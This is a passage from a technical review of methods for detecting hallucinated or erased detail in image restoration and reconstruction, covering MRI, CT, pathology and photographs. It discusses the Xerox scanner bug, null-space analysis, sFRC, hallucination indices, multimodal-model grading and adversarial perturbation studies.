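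Kriesel found the errors because the documents were inconsistent. The room sizes did not fit the drawing, and costs that should have been in ascending order were not. Such checks don't require the original, but they cannot catch a wrong digit in a number that can't be checked against anything else on the page. Scanning the plan again helped with one scanner model, which made different errors on each run, but not with another, which made the same errors every time.

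Xerox at first said that users would have to change two settings to cause the fault, according to a correction in HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel*. Kriesel then reproduced the fault at the compression setting Xerox had recommended and at a higher resolution than it advised. On 12 August 2013, Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could affect every compression mode, and it had to prepare a patch for hundreds of thousands of machines.

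The patch could not repair existing scans. Once an office has thrown away the paper, nobody can prove which character stood where the software reused a piece. The same applies to any restoration system whose operator keeps only the output, since every check in this section requires the input.

### Splitting an error into measured and unmeasured parts

Bhadra and colleagues' definition of hallucination depends on separating what the instrument recorded from what the prior supplied. For a linear forward model H, the singular value decomposition does this by breaking the instrument down into independent patterns:

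Hx = s₁(u₁·x)v₁ + s₂(u₂·x)v₂ + …

Each u is a pattern in the object, and u·x is the amount of that pattern in x. The instrument multiplies this amount by a gain s, called the singular value, and records the result as the amount of pattern v in the measurement. Patterns with a gain of zero make up the null space.

An instrument that adds two pixels responds when both rise together (positive gain) but not when one rises by as much as the other falls (zero gain). The edge (90, 10) is therefore the sum of a measured part, (50, 50), and a null-space part, (40, −40), which the instrument can't detect.

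A very small gain causes almost as much trouble as a gain of zero, because recovering the pattern means dividing by the gain, which magnifies the noise. Bhadra and colleagues therefore set a minimum gain and treat every pattern with a smaller gain as part of a "generalized" null space.

They calculate two maps of the error:

- **Measurement-space map:** the measured part of the output minus an estimate made from the input alone. The estimate divides each recorded pattern by its gain and leaves out the patterns below the minimum.
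- **Null-space map:** the null-space part of the output minus the null-space part of the true object. The map is set to zero wherever the output has no null-space content, so that an image made without a prior does not count as hallucinated.

For a reading of 100 from the original instrument, when the true object is the flat patch (50, 50), the maps are:

| Output | Measurement-space map | Null-space map |
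|---|---|---|
| (60, 60) | (10, 10) | (0, 0) |
| (90, 30) | (10, 10) | (30, −30) |
| (90, 10) | (0, 0) | (40, −40) |

The measurement-space map requires only the input, the output and the forward model. It contains much the same information as the residual, but shows where in the picture the mismatch is. The null-space map also requires the true object, which nobody has in live use, so researchers use this map in tests where they take a complete scan, discard some of the data and restore the image from the rest.

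Bhadra and colleagues ran such a test with a U-Net trained on 2,500 brain images from adults. They used 69 more adult images and 69 images from children with epilepsy to compare it with two methods that use no training images. To find hallucinated structures rather than scattered errors, they smoothed each null-space map, kept the strongest 5% of values and dropped regions smaller than 100 pixels. Within the remaining regions, they measured structural similarity to the true image, where 1 is a perfect match.

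The U-Net's median similarity on the adult images was 0.84, against 0.71 and 0.73 for the other methods. On the children's images it lost nearly all of this advantage, scoring 0.75 against 0.73 and 0.76. The children's images also came from different scanners, so age may not be the only reason for the drop. The procedure shows where the worst errors are, but because it keeps the strongest 5% of every map, it can flag regions even in an excellent reconstruction and so can't show how many images contain a hallucination.

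The flagged regions tended to appear in similar parts of the brain across images. A hospital could use maps from a test to decide which areas need extra caution in live scans, as long as the scanner, sampling pattern and patients are similar to those in the test.

The calculation is easy for a simulated single-coil scanner, because the software only has to separate measured frequencies from unmeasured ones. For other instruments, it can be very large. A general matrix linking 102,400 pixels to as many measurements has more than 10 billion entries, although approximate methods can avoid computing the full decomposition.

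### Pasting in a detail

Without the true object, a tester can still ask whether one particular detail could be false. A radiologist might want to know whether the system invented a cyst, or whether it missed a tumour in a region that looks normal. Iagaru and colleagues propose a manual check for such questions, which requires a known, linear forward model:

1. Confirm that the output is realistic and passes the data-consistency test.
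2. Find the feature in another image and place it over the region in question. To test whether the system invented something, use a patch of plain tissue instead.
3. Subtract the output from the new content in that region. The result is the change that the feature would make.
4. Project this change onto the null space, which removes everything the instrument would have recorded.
5. Add what is left to the output and blend the edges.
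6. Judge whether the new image is realistic and whether it differs from the output in a way that matters.

Blending can reintroduce a small measurable difference, so the tester should repeat the data-consistency test on the finished image.

The two-pixel example shows the three possible results. The reading is 100 and the system has returned the flat patch (50, 50):

| Content to try | Change | Change after projection | New image | Result |
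|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, (90, 10) | (40, −40) | (40, −40) | (90, 10) | Realistic and different |
| Brighter patch, (90, 90) | (40, 40) | (0, 0) | (50, 50) | Same as the output |
| Bright left pixel, (90, 50) | (40, 0) | (20, −20) | (70, 30) | Unrealistic |

The edge remains after the projection, so we cannot tell from the input whether the flat patch is correct. The projection removes the brighter patch, because the instrument would have recorded it. The bright left pixel becomes something that never occurs, and Iagaru and colleagues would take this as a sign that the system had not missed that detail.

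That last conclusion can be wrong. The left pixel can be 90, as in the edge (90, 10), but the tester missed this by keeping the right pixel at 50. Similarly, a feature in a scan might fit the measurements only if the surrounding tissue also changed. An unrealistic result rules out only the version the tester tried, so it is worth trying several sizes, positions and surroundings. A single realistic result among them proves that the input leaves the question open.

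Iagaru and colleagues applied the check to fastMRI brain scans with a simulated eightfold acceleration. One feature they tested was a pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac in a small gland near the centre of the brain. After the projection, the cyst still looked much as it had in the scan it came from, and the altered image was realistic. They then simulated a measurement of the altered image and gave that measurement to a U-Net. The reconstruction showed no cyst and closely resembled the reconstruction from the unaltered scan. If a patient had this cyst, the network would erase it, and the data-consistency test would not reveal the omission.

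A mass from another scan gave a different result. The sampled frequencies contained a substantial part of it, so the projection changed its appearance considerably. A consistent system could not have added or removed this mass in its original form. But the researchers could not decide whether the altered version was a realistic abnormality. If it was, the U-Net would have missed it. One cyst and one mass are too few to show which kinds of abnormality are generally safe from omission.

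Satellite images showed a similar contrast. The researchers could change buildings from good condition to poor with almost no effect on the low-resolution input, so no system could determine the buildings' condition from that input alone. When they tried to remove a group of houses, the projection only blurred them, so any system consistent with the input would have to show something similar there.

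The check covers only the features that someone thinks to try, and testing each one takes an expert's time. Repeatedly sampling a generative model can produce alternatives automatically, but the user has less control over which details vary.

### When the forward model is unknown

A tester needs a forward model to calculate a residual or a null space. If a photograph's blur is unknown, software can sometimes estimate it from the picture, but a mismatch may then come from a bad estimate. Other applications have no simple equation to estimate.

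Pathologists normally stain thin slices of tissue with chemical dyes before examining them under a microscope. A virtual staining network instead predicts the stained image from an image of unstained tissue, such as one showing autofluorescence, the faint light that tissue emits under illumination. *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents AQuA, a detector that looks for bad results without a chemically stained image for comparison. The final version appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2025.

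AQuA uses a second network in place of the missing forward model. This network converts the virtual stain back into an autofluorescence image, which the staining network then stains again. After several cycles, a classifier uses the series of images to label the original virtual stain as acceptable or unacceptable. Errors can build up over the cycles, which gives the classifier more information than a single comparison would.

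Huang and colleagues report that AQuA distinguished acceptable virtual stains from unacceptable ones with 99.8% accuracy and matched pathologists' assessments 98.5% of the time. *AI Watching AI*, UCLA Samueli's announcement of the study, discloses a patent application that lists three of the researchers as inventors.

Figures like these depend on which errors the test images contain. A detector that recognizes crude failures may still miss a small false detail in an otherwise good image, so a laboratory testing a detector should include images with subtle errors.

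The share of flags that are false alarms depends on how common bad images are. Suppose a detector catches 99% of bad images and wrongly flags 4% of good ones. If one image in 100 is bad, only about one flag in five will be correct. A laboratory would need to measure both rates on its own slides and have enough staff to review the flagged images.

Replacing the forward model with a network does not remove the ambiguity either. If the staining network adds a false cell nucleus and the second network converts the result back into the same autofluorescence image, the cycle will show no mismatch. The classifier may still flag the nucleus, but it is then relying on a prior learned in its own training.

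## Testing outputs against a known original

A paired test can reveal false detail in the null space, which a comparison with the input cannot do. The tester takes a full measurement of an object, discards part of the data, restores an image from the rest, and compares it with the image from the full measurement.

### How to run a paired test

1. Collect full measurements of objects like those the system will meet in use, and keep them out of its training data.
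2. Make a reference image from each one, using a method without a learned prior. For a fully sampled MRI scan, an inverse Fourier transform is enough. If a neural network makes the reference, any detail it invents will count as true.
3. Degrade each measurement the way the real instrument would, with the same sampling pattern, blur and noise.
4. Restore the degraded version with the settings that users will have. If the system draws its outputs at random, restore each input several times.
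5. Compare each output with its reference region by region, and have an expert inspect the regions that differ most.

Many published tests replace the last step with a single score for the whole image. The most common is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For grey levels from 0 to 255, it is

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

Suppose a restored scan of 320 by 320 pixels has an ordinary error of about 5 grey levels in every pixel, so its mean squared error is 25. Now the system adds a false lesion of 6 by 6 pixels that is 50 levels too bright. The lesion's squared errors total 36 × 2,500 = 90,000, but the score spreads them over 102,400 pixels:

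| Area compared | Mean squared error without the lesion | With the lesion | Drop in PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scan | 25 | 25.9 | 0.15 dB |
| 64 by 64 pixels around the lesion | 25 | 47.0 | 2.7 dB |
| 16 by 16 pixels around the lesion | 25 | 376.6 | 11.8 dB |

PSNR would rank the scan with the false lesion above a slightly noisier scan without one. If the scan without the lesion had an ordinary error of 6 levels, it would score 1.6 dB lower.

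Structural similarity (SSIM) has the same weakness. It compares brightness, contrast and pattern within a small window, repeats this across the image and averages the results. If the windows measure 7 by 7 pixels, the false lesion overlaps 144 of 98,596 windows. If every window would score 0.960 without the lesion, and those 144 score zero with it, the average falls only to 0.959.

This also happens with real outputs. Kim and colleagues show examples from industrial photographs and brain tumour scans in which an output with false content scores better on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS than a slightly blurred but correct one. LPIPS compares the features a neural network extracts from each image.

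### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

The second fastMRI challenge combined a whole-image score with expert review. As Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020) describe in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, the organizers collected 7,299 brain scans and held back the full data for 894 of them. Eight groups submitted 19 entries across three tracks. Two tracks used Siemens scans, one with a fourfold cut in data and the other with an eightfold cut. The third, called Transfer, used GE and Philips scans with a fourfold cut, but entrants could train only on the Siemens data.

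The three entries with the highest SSIM scores in each track became finalists. A neuroradiologist then chose six cases per track, including tumours, strokes and surgical changes. Six radiologists, who did not know which team had produced which image, compared the finalists' images with the reference and ranked them by how well they showed the abnormality.

The company AIRS Medical won all three tracks, with average ranks of 1.36, 1.28 and 1.11, where 1 is the best possible. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also had the best average rank. SSIM was less useful when scores were close. In the fourfold track, the team ATB had an average SSIM of 0.960 and Neurospin had 0.959, but the radiologists preferred Neurospin.

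SSIM was therefore a fair guide to which finalist was best, but not to whether any of them was good enough. Several radiologists said none of the images in the eightfold and Transfer tracks would be acceptable, even though the winner's average SSIM was 0.952 in one and 0.940 in the other.

The radiologists also noticed false structures in finalists' images from all three tracks:

- At fourfold acceleration, Neurospin's network produced a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal.
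- At eightfold acceleration, ATB's network added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid. It also blurred the edge of a tumour.
- In the Transfer track, a network from the team ResoNNance added what looked like a vessel or a sulcus, one of the grooves in the brain's surface.

In other cases, a network made an abnormality look like normal anatomy. Muckley and colleagues report that the images with false structures had high SSIM scores.

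The choice of reference also affected the scores. The reference images contained noise in the air around the head, so removing that noise lowered an image's SSIM. One team set the air to almost zero and lost about 0.3 in SSIM, though the change made no clinical difference. When the organizers rescored the entries without the background, that team still missed the final, but ATB would have reached the Transfer final. In the previous year's challenge, one entrant had trained a network to put the noise back. A tester can avoid this problem by excluding the background before calculating any score.

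The organizers did not measure hallucinations automatically, because they knew of no method for doing so.

### Comparing small patches by frequency

Kc and colleagues developed scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC) to find such errors automatically. It compares small patches of the output with the original, so a local error isn't averaged out across the whole image. It also separates each patch into coarse and fine patterns, because small hallucinations tend to appear at particular levels of detail.

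The software takes a patch from the output and the patch at the same position in the reference, and calculates the Fourier transform of each. It then sorts the frequencies into rings, from coarse patterns at the centre to fine ones at the edge. For each ring, it calculates

FRC = Σ F₁(q) F₂*(q) / √(Σ |F₁(q)|² × Σ |F₂(q)|²)

F₁ and F₂ are the two transforms, the sums run over all frequencies q in the ring, and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. A result of 1 means the patterns in the ring match in shape and position.

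Suppose a ring contains two frequencies, with values of 4 and 3 in the reference. An output with the same values has a correlation of 25/25 = 1. If the output inverts the second pattern, making it dark where it should be light, the second value becomes −3 and the correlation falls to (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28. An output with values of 2 and 1.5 also has a correlation of 1, because the formula doesn't depend on overall strength. A lesion on a perfectly flat background could therefore lose half its contrast without lowering the correlation.

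The correlation usually starts near 1 in the coarse rings and falls towards the fine ones, where noise dominates even in a faithful image. The software records the frequency at which the correlation first drops below a set level, which was 0.5 for the CT tests. If that frequency is too low, the patch is a candidate hallucination.

To set the threshold for "too early", the tester finds the drop-off frequency of each patch that experts have confirmed as hallucinated, then adds a tiny margin to the highest. If three confirmed patches drop off at 0.28, 0.31 and 0.35, the threshold is just above 0.35. The tester would then flag a new patch that drops off at 0.30, but not one that lasts until 0.45.

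This rule catches every example used to set it, but it doesn't account for faithful patches. A single mislabelled patch with a late drop-off would raise the threshold and could produce many false alarms. Mislabelling is a real risk because the two experts in Kim and colleagues' study agreed poorly on which patches were hallucinated.

For CT, Kc and colleagues consulted a medical officer, then marked false plaques, indentations and distorted small structures in five images. They used these marks to set a threshold of 0.35 cycles per millimetre, then lowered it to 0.33 (about a third of the highest frequency the pixels can represent) because all three kinds of error still triggered flags at that value. They chose patches of 64 by 64 pixels because patches of 96 by 96 or more tended to hide small errors, while those of 32 by 32 or less caused more false alarms.

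For MRI, they replaced the expert labels with the kind of null-space map Bhadra and colleagues had developed. They adjusted the settings on one image until the flags mostly overlapped with the false structures on the map.

### What sFRC flagged

In the CT test, two GANs enlarged images fourfold. Both were trained on images that the scanner's software had made with a smooth filter. The researchers tested them on 188 smooth images and on versions of the same 188 images made with a sharp filter, which was not used in training. Each set contained 12,032 patches. The MRI test used 196 patches from four scans of children and a U-Net trained on adult scans.

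| Test | Method | Share of patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CT, familiar (smooth) images | First GAN | 3.7% |
| | Second GAN | 4.2% |
| | Ordinary interpolation | 36.8% |
| CT, unfamiliar (sharp) images | First GAN | 6.5% |
| | Second GAN | 7.5% |
| | Ordinary interpolation | 39.0% |
| MRI, nearly complete data | Inverse Fourier transform | 1.0% |
| MRI, a third of the data | Inverse Fourier transform | 30.6% |
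| | U-Net | 21.9% |
| | Older method without training images | 21.4% |

The share of flagged patches rose by about three quarters when the GANs processed unfamiliar images. Besides the kinds of error used for tuning, the flagged patches contained merged structures, missing details and a region of fat that looked like air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air where it should not be, so that last error could affect a diagnosis.

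PSNR and SSIM did not capture much of this. The second GAN scored better than the first on both measures in both sets, yet received more flags. For MRI, the U-Net's SSIM was only about 0.03 below that of the nearly complete data, but the U-Net had 43 flagged patches, compared with 2 for the nearly complete data.

A flag means only that a patch does not match the reference, so these percentages are not hallucination rates in the sense used here. Interpolation only blurs an image, but it received five to ten times as many flags as the GANs. When Kc and colleagues tried sFRC on images with ordinary streaks, distortion, blur and noise, it flagged most patches. The method is most informative for outputs that already look sharp and clean, and an expert still has to decide whether the flagged detail is false and whether it matters.

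The study does not measure how often sFRC flags a faithful patch. The closest figure is the 1% for nearly complete MRI data, but it comes from only 196 patches and a method with no learned prior. The researchers judged one flag on the second GAN's output to be a probable false alarm, and say false alarms might explain that GAN's higher total. A medical officer who helped review the flagged MRI patches found an anomaly in the great majority, though some of these might not matter in practice.

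The method also missed errors visible to the eye. Some false structures in the CT images fell across several patches, so no single patch differed enough to trigger a flag. Neighbouring slices often showed the same error more clearly, and the software flagged it there. A tester should therefore run sFRC on a whole stack of slices rather than on one image.

All the CT test images and the five images used for tuning came from the same patient. The figures show that the method can work, but they are a poor basis for predicting results in other patients.

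sFRC's results depend on its settings, so a report that it "found no hallucinations" means little without them. In one test, the researchers applied sFRC to a sparse-view CT image that a recent reconstruction method had made from 36 X-ray views, far fewer than usual. With the earlier threshold of 0.33 and the same patch size as before, sFRC flagged nothing. After they raised the threshold to 0.50 and reduced the patches to 48 by 48 pixels, it flagged several regions. With a medical officer, they confirmed errors including changes to the bowel, false dark bands and a missing boundary between muscles.

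Kc and colleagues suggest plotting the share of flagged patches against the threshold instead of choosing one threshold. For the first GAN, the curve for unfamiliar images lies above the one for familiar images. But these curves show only how many patches the software flags. Checking how many flags are correct would require labelled examples at every level of detail, and these do not yet exist.

Artificial hallucinations might help with this kind of testing. Kim and colleagues built a dataset of 4,350 restored brain images and inserted false patches at known positions in 2,900 of them. To do this, they steered a diffusion model away from the true image inside chosen patches and kept the rest close to an ordinary reconstruction. In half of the altered images, the false patches are extrinsic, meaning that they agree with the measurement. Two experts who tried to tell altered images from ordinary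 reconstructions were right 50.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Because the dataset records where every inserted error is, a tester can use it to measure both missed errors and false alarms. The inserted errors may differ from those a particular system makes, so good results on them would not be enough to approve a detector.

### Comparing many outputs at once

sFRC judges one output at a time. Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, instead measure how a generative system behaves over many attempts on the same object. They simulate repeated noisy measurements of a known image and restore each one. They compare the results with the true image plus ordinary noise, adjusted so that both sets look equally noisy. This second set contains no hallucinations, because no learned model has processed it.

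The index is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions:

H = √(1 − ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx)

Here p is the distribution of restored images and q is the distribution of true images with noise. H is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If half the outputs follow q exactly and the other half lie completely outside it, then H = √(1 − √0.5), or about 0.54. For real images, the researchers treat both distributions as Gaussian to simplify the calculation.

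One test of the index used electron microscope images of neurons, with 64 noisy measurements of each. As the diffusion model removed more noise, the mean squared error fell but the index rose. Stopping the model early left more visible noise and less invented structure. This is another reason not to choose the strongest denoising setting just because it has the lowest average error.

For many commercial products, the index cannot separate a good system from a bad one. If a system is claimed to return a noise-free image, the comparison set is a single exact image, so the index is always 100%.

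Kc and colleagues compared sFRC with a Hellinger distance on their four MRI scans. The distance was 0.230 for the U-Net, 0.233 for the plain reconstruction from a third of the data, and 0.264 for the plain reconstruction from nearly complete data. Lower values should be better, so the most faithful method scored worst. This supports their argument that a single number for the whole image can miss local errors. It is weaker evidence against the index itself, because Tivnan and colleagues defined it for repeated outputs of a generative model, and these methods return one fixed output per input.

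### Grading enlarged photographs

Two recent methods for photographs use multimodal models, which process both images and text, to separate harmless differences from serious errors.

*Hallucination Score* gave GPT-4o the small input, the enlarged output and the original, and instructed it to ignore blur and missing detail. The model returned a score from 1 (severe hallucinations) to 5 (none) and a short explanation.

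To check GPT-4o's scores, 11 people rated 276 outputs from three diffusion models. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the average human rating was 0.54, where 1 means the two rankings are in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-4o's scores were about as far from the human average as a typical individual rater's.

On a larger set of 3,000 outputs per model, GPT-4o gave a score of 1 or 2 to 56% of the images from the worst diffusion model, PASD, and to 19% of those from a model that does not use diffusion. Simple interpolation averaged 4.67 out of 5, since its blurry images contain little invented detail. Across all models, outputs with more hallucinations tended to score slightly higher on MUSIQ, a standard quality measure that uses only the finished picture.

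The researchers also tried to reduce hallucinations through further training. GPT-4o was too expensive for this, and its written answers do not provide the gradients that training needs. Instead, they used two image-recognition networks to measure how closely the output's features matched the original's, and added MUSIQ to preserve sharpness. With the best-performing set of features, 200 training steps raised the average score from 2.54 to 3.74 for PASD and from 2.99 to 3.85 for another model, SeeSR.

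The training also moved the outputs further from the originals in pixel values, lowering PSNR by about 1.0 dB for PASD and 0.7 dB for SeeSR. The quality term was essential. When the researchers trained SeeSR only to match the final layer of features, the hallucination score rose to 4.25, but MUSIQ fell from 69 to 32. A developer who trains only to reduce hallucination may therefore get a blurry product. The researchers also warn that their training reduces only implausible errors, and that plausible ones may remain.

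Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, replace the single overall grade with many small comparisons. A vision-language model lists visible items in the original, including objects, text, colours, shapes and textures. It writes a question and a short answer about each one, then does the same for the enlarged output. The software measures how strongly each image supports each answer:

support = average log-probability of the answer with the image − the same without any image

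The questions about the original reveal what the system lost or changed. For each question, the software subtracts the output's support for the answer from the original's. The questions about the output reveal additions, so the software subtracts the original's support from the output's and counts only differences above 0.5. It also leaves out answers that have too little support in the image they came from. The final score is the sum of the averages for the two sets of questions, and a higher score means more hallucination.

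Suppose a shop sign reads "OPEN" in the original and "OVEN" in the output. If the answer "OPEN" has a support of 3 in the original and −1 in the output, it contributes 4 to the first average. If "OVEN" has a support of 3 in the output and −1 in the original, it contributes 3.5 to the second average. A user can trace the score back to the sign, which they couldn't do with a single grade.

Ryou and colleagues tested the method on 540 outputs from six generative models. Two hundred people took part, and each output received about 20 ratings. The table gives the Spearman correlation with the average rating:

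| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.01 |
| PSNR | 0.16 |
| Similarity of CLIP features (the best of the conventional measures) | 0.28 |
| One overall grade, short instructions | 0.50 |
| One overall grade, *Hallucination Score* instructions | 0.54 |
| VHA | 0.62 |
| VHA+, a small network trained to predict VHA | 0.66 |

Using only the questions about the original reduces the correlation to 0.52, and using only those about the output reduces it to 0.47. Questions about colour, shape and texture are much less useful alone (0.20) than questions about scenes, objects and text (0.54).

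The overall grades in this table came from Qwen3-VL-8B, the same small open model that VHA used, rather than GPT-4o. This makes the comparison fair to both procedures, but it does not show that VHA beats the original version of *Hallucination Score*. Newer models might do better with either procedure.

VHA took 101 seconds per pair of images on one graphics processor, while VHA+ took 17 milliseconds. VHA+ is fast enough to use in training, and Ryou and colleagues retrained an enlargement model with it. On one set of real photographs, retraining lowered the VHA+ score by 31% but the full VHA score by only 7%, so most of the apparent gain was specific to the measure used in training. A developer who trains against a hallucination score should report results on a different one.

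A correlation of 0.6 is high enough for comparing two systems over hundreds of photographs, but too low for approving a single picture. The human ratings also have limits, because they measure how serious a change looked, and a small change to a number plate can look trivial.

### Choosing a test

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss or misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR and SSIM | A reference image | Small false structures |
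| Ranking by radiologists | Reference images and experts' time | Errors outside the few cases they review |
| sFRC | An aligned reference and confirmed examples of false detail | Lost contrast and errors split between patches; it also flags blur |
| Hallucination Index | A known original and many outputs for it | The location of an error; all differences between noise-free systems |
| *Hallucination Score* | The input, the original and a multimodal model | Plausible false detail; the contribution of each error |
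| VHA | The original and a vision-language model | Anything the generated questions do not cover |

For scans, sFRC is the most practical way to decide which regions an expert should inspect. For photographs, VHA+ can screen large numbers of outputs, and the full version can help explain the worst ones. If a particular kind of content matters, testing it directly is better, for example by checking whether every number plate still shows the same characters. *CHEM* (2025) describes a similar test for galaxy images, with a hallucination rate based on the objects and clumps that software detects.

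None of these methods can make up for an unrealistic input. In the CT test, Kc and colleagues made the small images without simulating blur or noise, and they acknowledged that this kept the problem simple. Real low-resolution hospital scans would contain both, so the networks might do worse on them.

Starting from a finished image instead of raw data can make the task easier without the tester noticing. Suppose a scanner measured 160 frequency lines and its software added 160 lines of zeros to enlarge the picture. A tester converts the picture back into 320 lines and keeps a quarter of them, the central 26 plus 54 others, evenly spaced. About 51 of the 80 lines kept will contain real data. The system receives almost a third of what the scanner measured, and many of the lines it has to fill in should be zero. The test results will overstate how well it handles a true fourfold cut.

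Raw data do not remove the problem entirely. The fastMRI organizers simulated fast scans by deleting lines from complete ones, but in a real fast scan the signal may fade differently during recording. Muckley and colleagues did not show that simulated and real fast scans are equivalent, and they recommend confirming the results on real fast scans before any clinical use.

The tester then needs a fast scan and a full scan of the same person, who may move between them. With the MRI settings for sFRC, a shift of just over one pixel, about a millimetre, would be enough to flag a perfect copy whose patterns were equally strong in every direction. The tester must therefore align the two scans carefully before comparing them, and can use a second full scan of the same person to see how many flags come from movement and noise alone.

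## Testing with rare features, small disturbances and unfamiliar inputs

A paired test measures how a system performs on the cases in the test set, most of which are ordinary. Suppose one scan in 1,000 shows a certain abnormality. A random sample of 500 scans will contain no example of it about 61% of the time, so a system that always erases the abnormality could easily pass. Even if the sample did contain one example, erasing it would barely change the average score.

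The prior does the most harm when an input is unfamiliar or contains rare features or small disturbances. *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly* (Tricard, Brandstätter and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect in a simple Gaussian model. A system that weighs a noisy reading against what is normal keeps only a fraction r/(1 + r) of any departure from the normal average, where r is the variance among normal images divided by the variance of the noise. A lesion therefore loses half its contrast if the two variances are equal, and a tenth if r is 9. The instrument recorded this contrast, so this loss adds to anything hidden in the null space. Pulling readings towards normal gives the lowest average error on normal images, so training for accuracy encourages it.

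A tester can look for these failures by changing how often a feature appears in the training data, disturbing the input slightly, or using unfamiliar kinds of input.

### Changing how common a feature is in training

An early experiment of this kind used image translation, in which a network predicts one type of scan from another. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, translated FLAIR brain scans into T1 scans, which show the same tissue with different contrast. They had 1,700 synthetic slices, half of them with tumours, and set aside 300 for testing. From the rest they built 11 training sets, in which the share of T1 images with tumours ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained a network on each set with each of three methods, giving 33 networks. They then used a classifier to check each translated test slice for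 a tumour.

CycleGAN, which learns from unmatched FLAIR and T1 images, was affected most. The more tumours its T1 training images contained, the more appeared in its outputs. When trained with only healthy T1 images, it removed tumours, and with only diseased ones, it added tumours to healthy brains. During training, CycleGAN translates each output back and penalizes any difference from the input, but this did not prevent the errors. A network can encode the information it needs for the return translation in an output that looks wrong.

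A conditional GAN trained on matched pairs gave steadier tumour counts, although its pixel error still varied with the mix of training images. The network trained only to minimize pixel error was the least affected, and clearly failed on tumours only when its training images contained none. After training only on diseased brains, it could still translate healthy ones, probably because a brain with a tumour also contains plenty of healthy tissue.

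The classifier was only 80% accurate, so it would mislabel about 60 of the 300 slices even if every translation were perfect. This makes the trend across training mixes more informative than any single count. The researchers deliberately chose extreme mixes and call their example a caricature. Later work supports their finding about the simplest method. Rassmann, Kügler and colleagues (2025), in *Regression is all you need for medical image translation*, found no systematic benefit from diffusion sampling over plain regression in this task.

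Tricard and colleagues recently trained diffusion models and the closely related flow models on brain slices without tumours, then tested them on real tumours, using 32 or 64 of 256 frequency lines. For each of eight reconstruction methods, they drew 16 images per scan, averaged them and subtracted an estimate of the same brain without disease. They counted a large remainder as a possible tumour.

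They then repeated the test with a change they call anchoring. Where the scanner measured a pattern precisely, anchoring keeps the measured value, and the model generates only the rest. At an average of one false mark per four slices, the share of tumours detected rose from 38.8% to 47.5%. The area under the ROC curve, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, rose from 78.4% to 84.6%. The scanner data were the same with and without anchoring, so the unmodified methods had failed to use evidence in those data.

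None of the training sets in this experiment contained tumours, so it covers only one end of the range that Cohen and colleagues explored. It does not show how many tumours a training set would need before the problem went away.

Reconstruction methods can sometimes recover features that were absent from their training images. In *On the Utility of Foundation Models for Fast MRI* (2025), three methods recovered joint replacements, swelling and tumours at fourfold acceleration, although the images used to train their priors included none of these. These are selected examples of large abnormalities, which usually leave clear traces in the measured frequencies. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* warns that reconstruction can also add features common among the training subjects to the scan of a patient who lacks them.

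To run this test, a developer has to choose the feature, the training mixes and a way to score the outputs. The mixes should include the feature at 0% and at its real frequency, since a result at 50% is weak evidence about a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A detector can score the outputs by searching the restored scans for known abnormalities. *Mind the Detail* (2025) used this method, measuring the share of annotated abnormalities that a separate detection network found. The score is less reliable if the detector misses abnormalities that are present in the restored scans. A hospital that buys a finished product cannot retrain it, but can still insert rare features into test scans.

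### Searching for the worst small disturbance

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, asked how much damage a tiny change to the input can do. Their software starts with a random change r to the image and adjusts it step by step to increase

½ × (change in the output)² − (λ/2) × (size of r)²

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. They tested six networks for MRI and CT. For comparison, they ran the disturbed inputs through an older method based on sparsity, to check that the network was at fault rather than the measurement.

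Disturbances that were nearly invisible in the original image caused severe errors in three MRI networks and a CT network, although the CT network was less unstable than the others. In Deep MRI, one of the MRI networks, even the smallest disturbance tested, which was completely invisible, produced false structures that would be hard to dismiss as errors. In another MRI network, a small heart shape inserted into a brain scan faded away as the disturbance grew.

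The researchers also inserted card symbols and letters large enough to see. Deep MRI restored them well, although its training images contained nothing like them. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost them all. Networks that did well on one of these two tests tended to do badly on the other, so a tester needs to run both.

Genzel, Macdonald and März (*Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, 2020; final version 2022) objected that Antun and colleagues had searched for harmful disturbances only against the networks, and argued that an older method should also be tested with disturbances designed against it. They did this for total variation (TV) minimization, which favours images made of flat regions, and compared it with more than 25 networks that they trained themselves.

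The table shows some of their results for knee scans reconstructed from about 17% of the frequencies. The figures are average errors relative to the size of the image. Both kinds of disturbance were 2.5% of the size of the measurement.

| Method | No disturbance | Random noise | Worst disturbance found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV minimization | 8.39% | 8.65% | 12.96% |
| U-Net | 8.18% | 8.27% | 9.84% |
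| ItNet, which repeatedly corrects its output against the input | 7.08% | 7.22% | 9.20% |

Both networks were more accurate than TV minimization in every column, and the worst disturbance harmed them less. This is good evidence that neural networks do not have to be unstable, but weaker evidence about hallucinations, because the average error can be low even when an image contains a small false structure. At the larger disturbances, the networks added tiny vessel-like structures in the fat around the knee, while the central region stayed largely intact. Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that their error measure is insensitive to some visible distortions.

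Software can also misread a stable reconstruction. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers searched for disturbances that would make a classifier mislabel the restored images. They found such disturbances for every reconstruction method they tested, including TV minimization, although a person could still read the digits.

### Provoking a chosen hallucination

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, searched for small changes to scanner data that would make a network insert a particular detail. They made a target image by drawing a short white line in the centre of the network's normal output. Over 150 steps, their software adjusted the scanner data until the new output matched the target. No recorded value could change by more than 0.000001.

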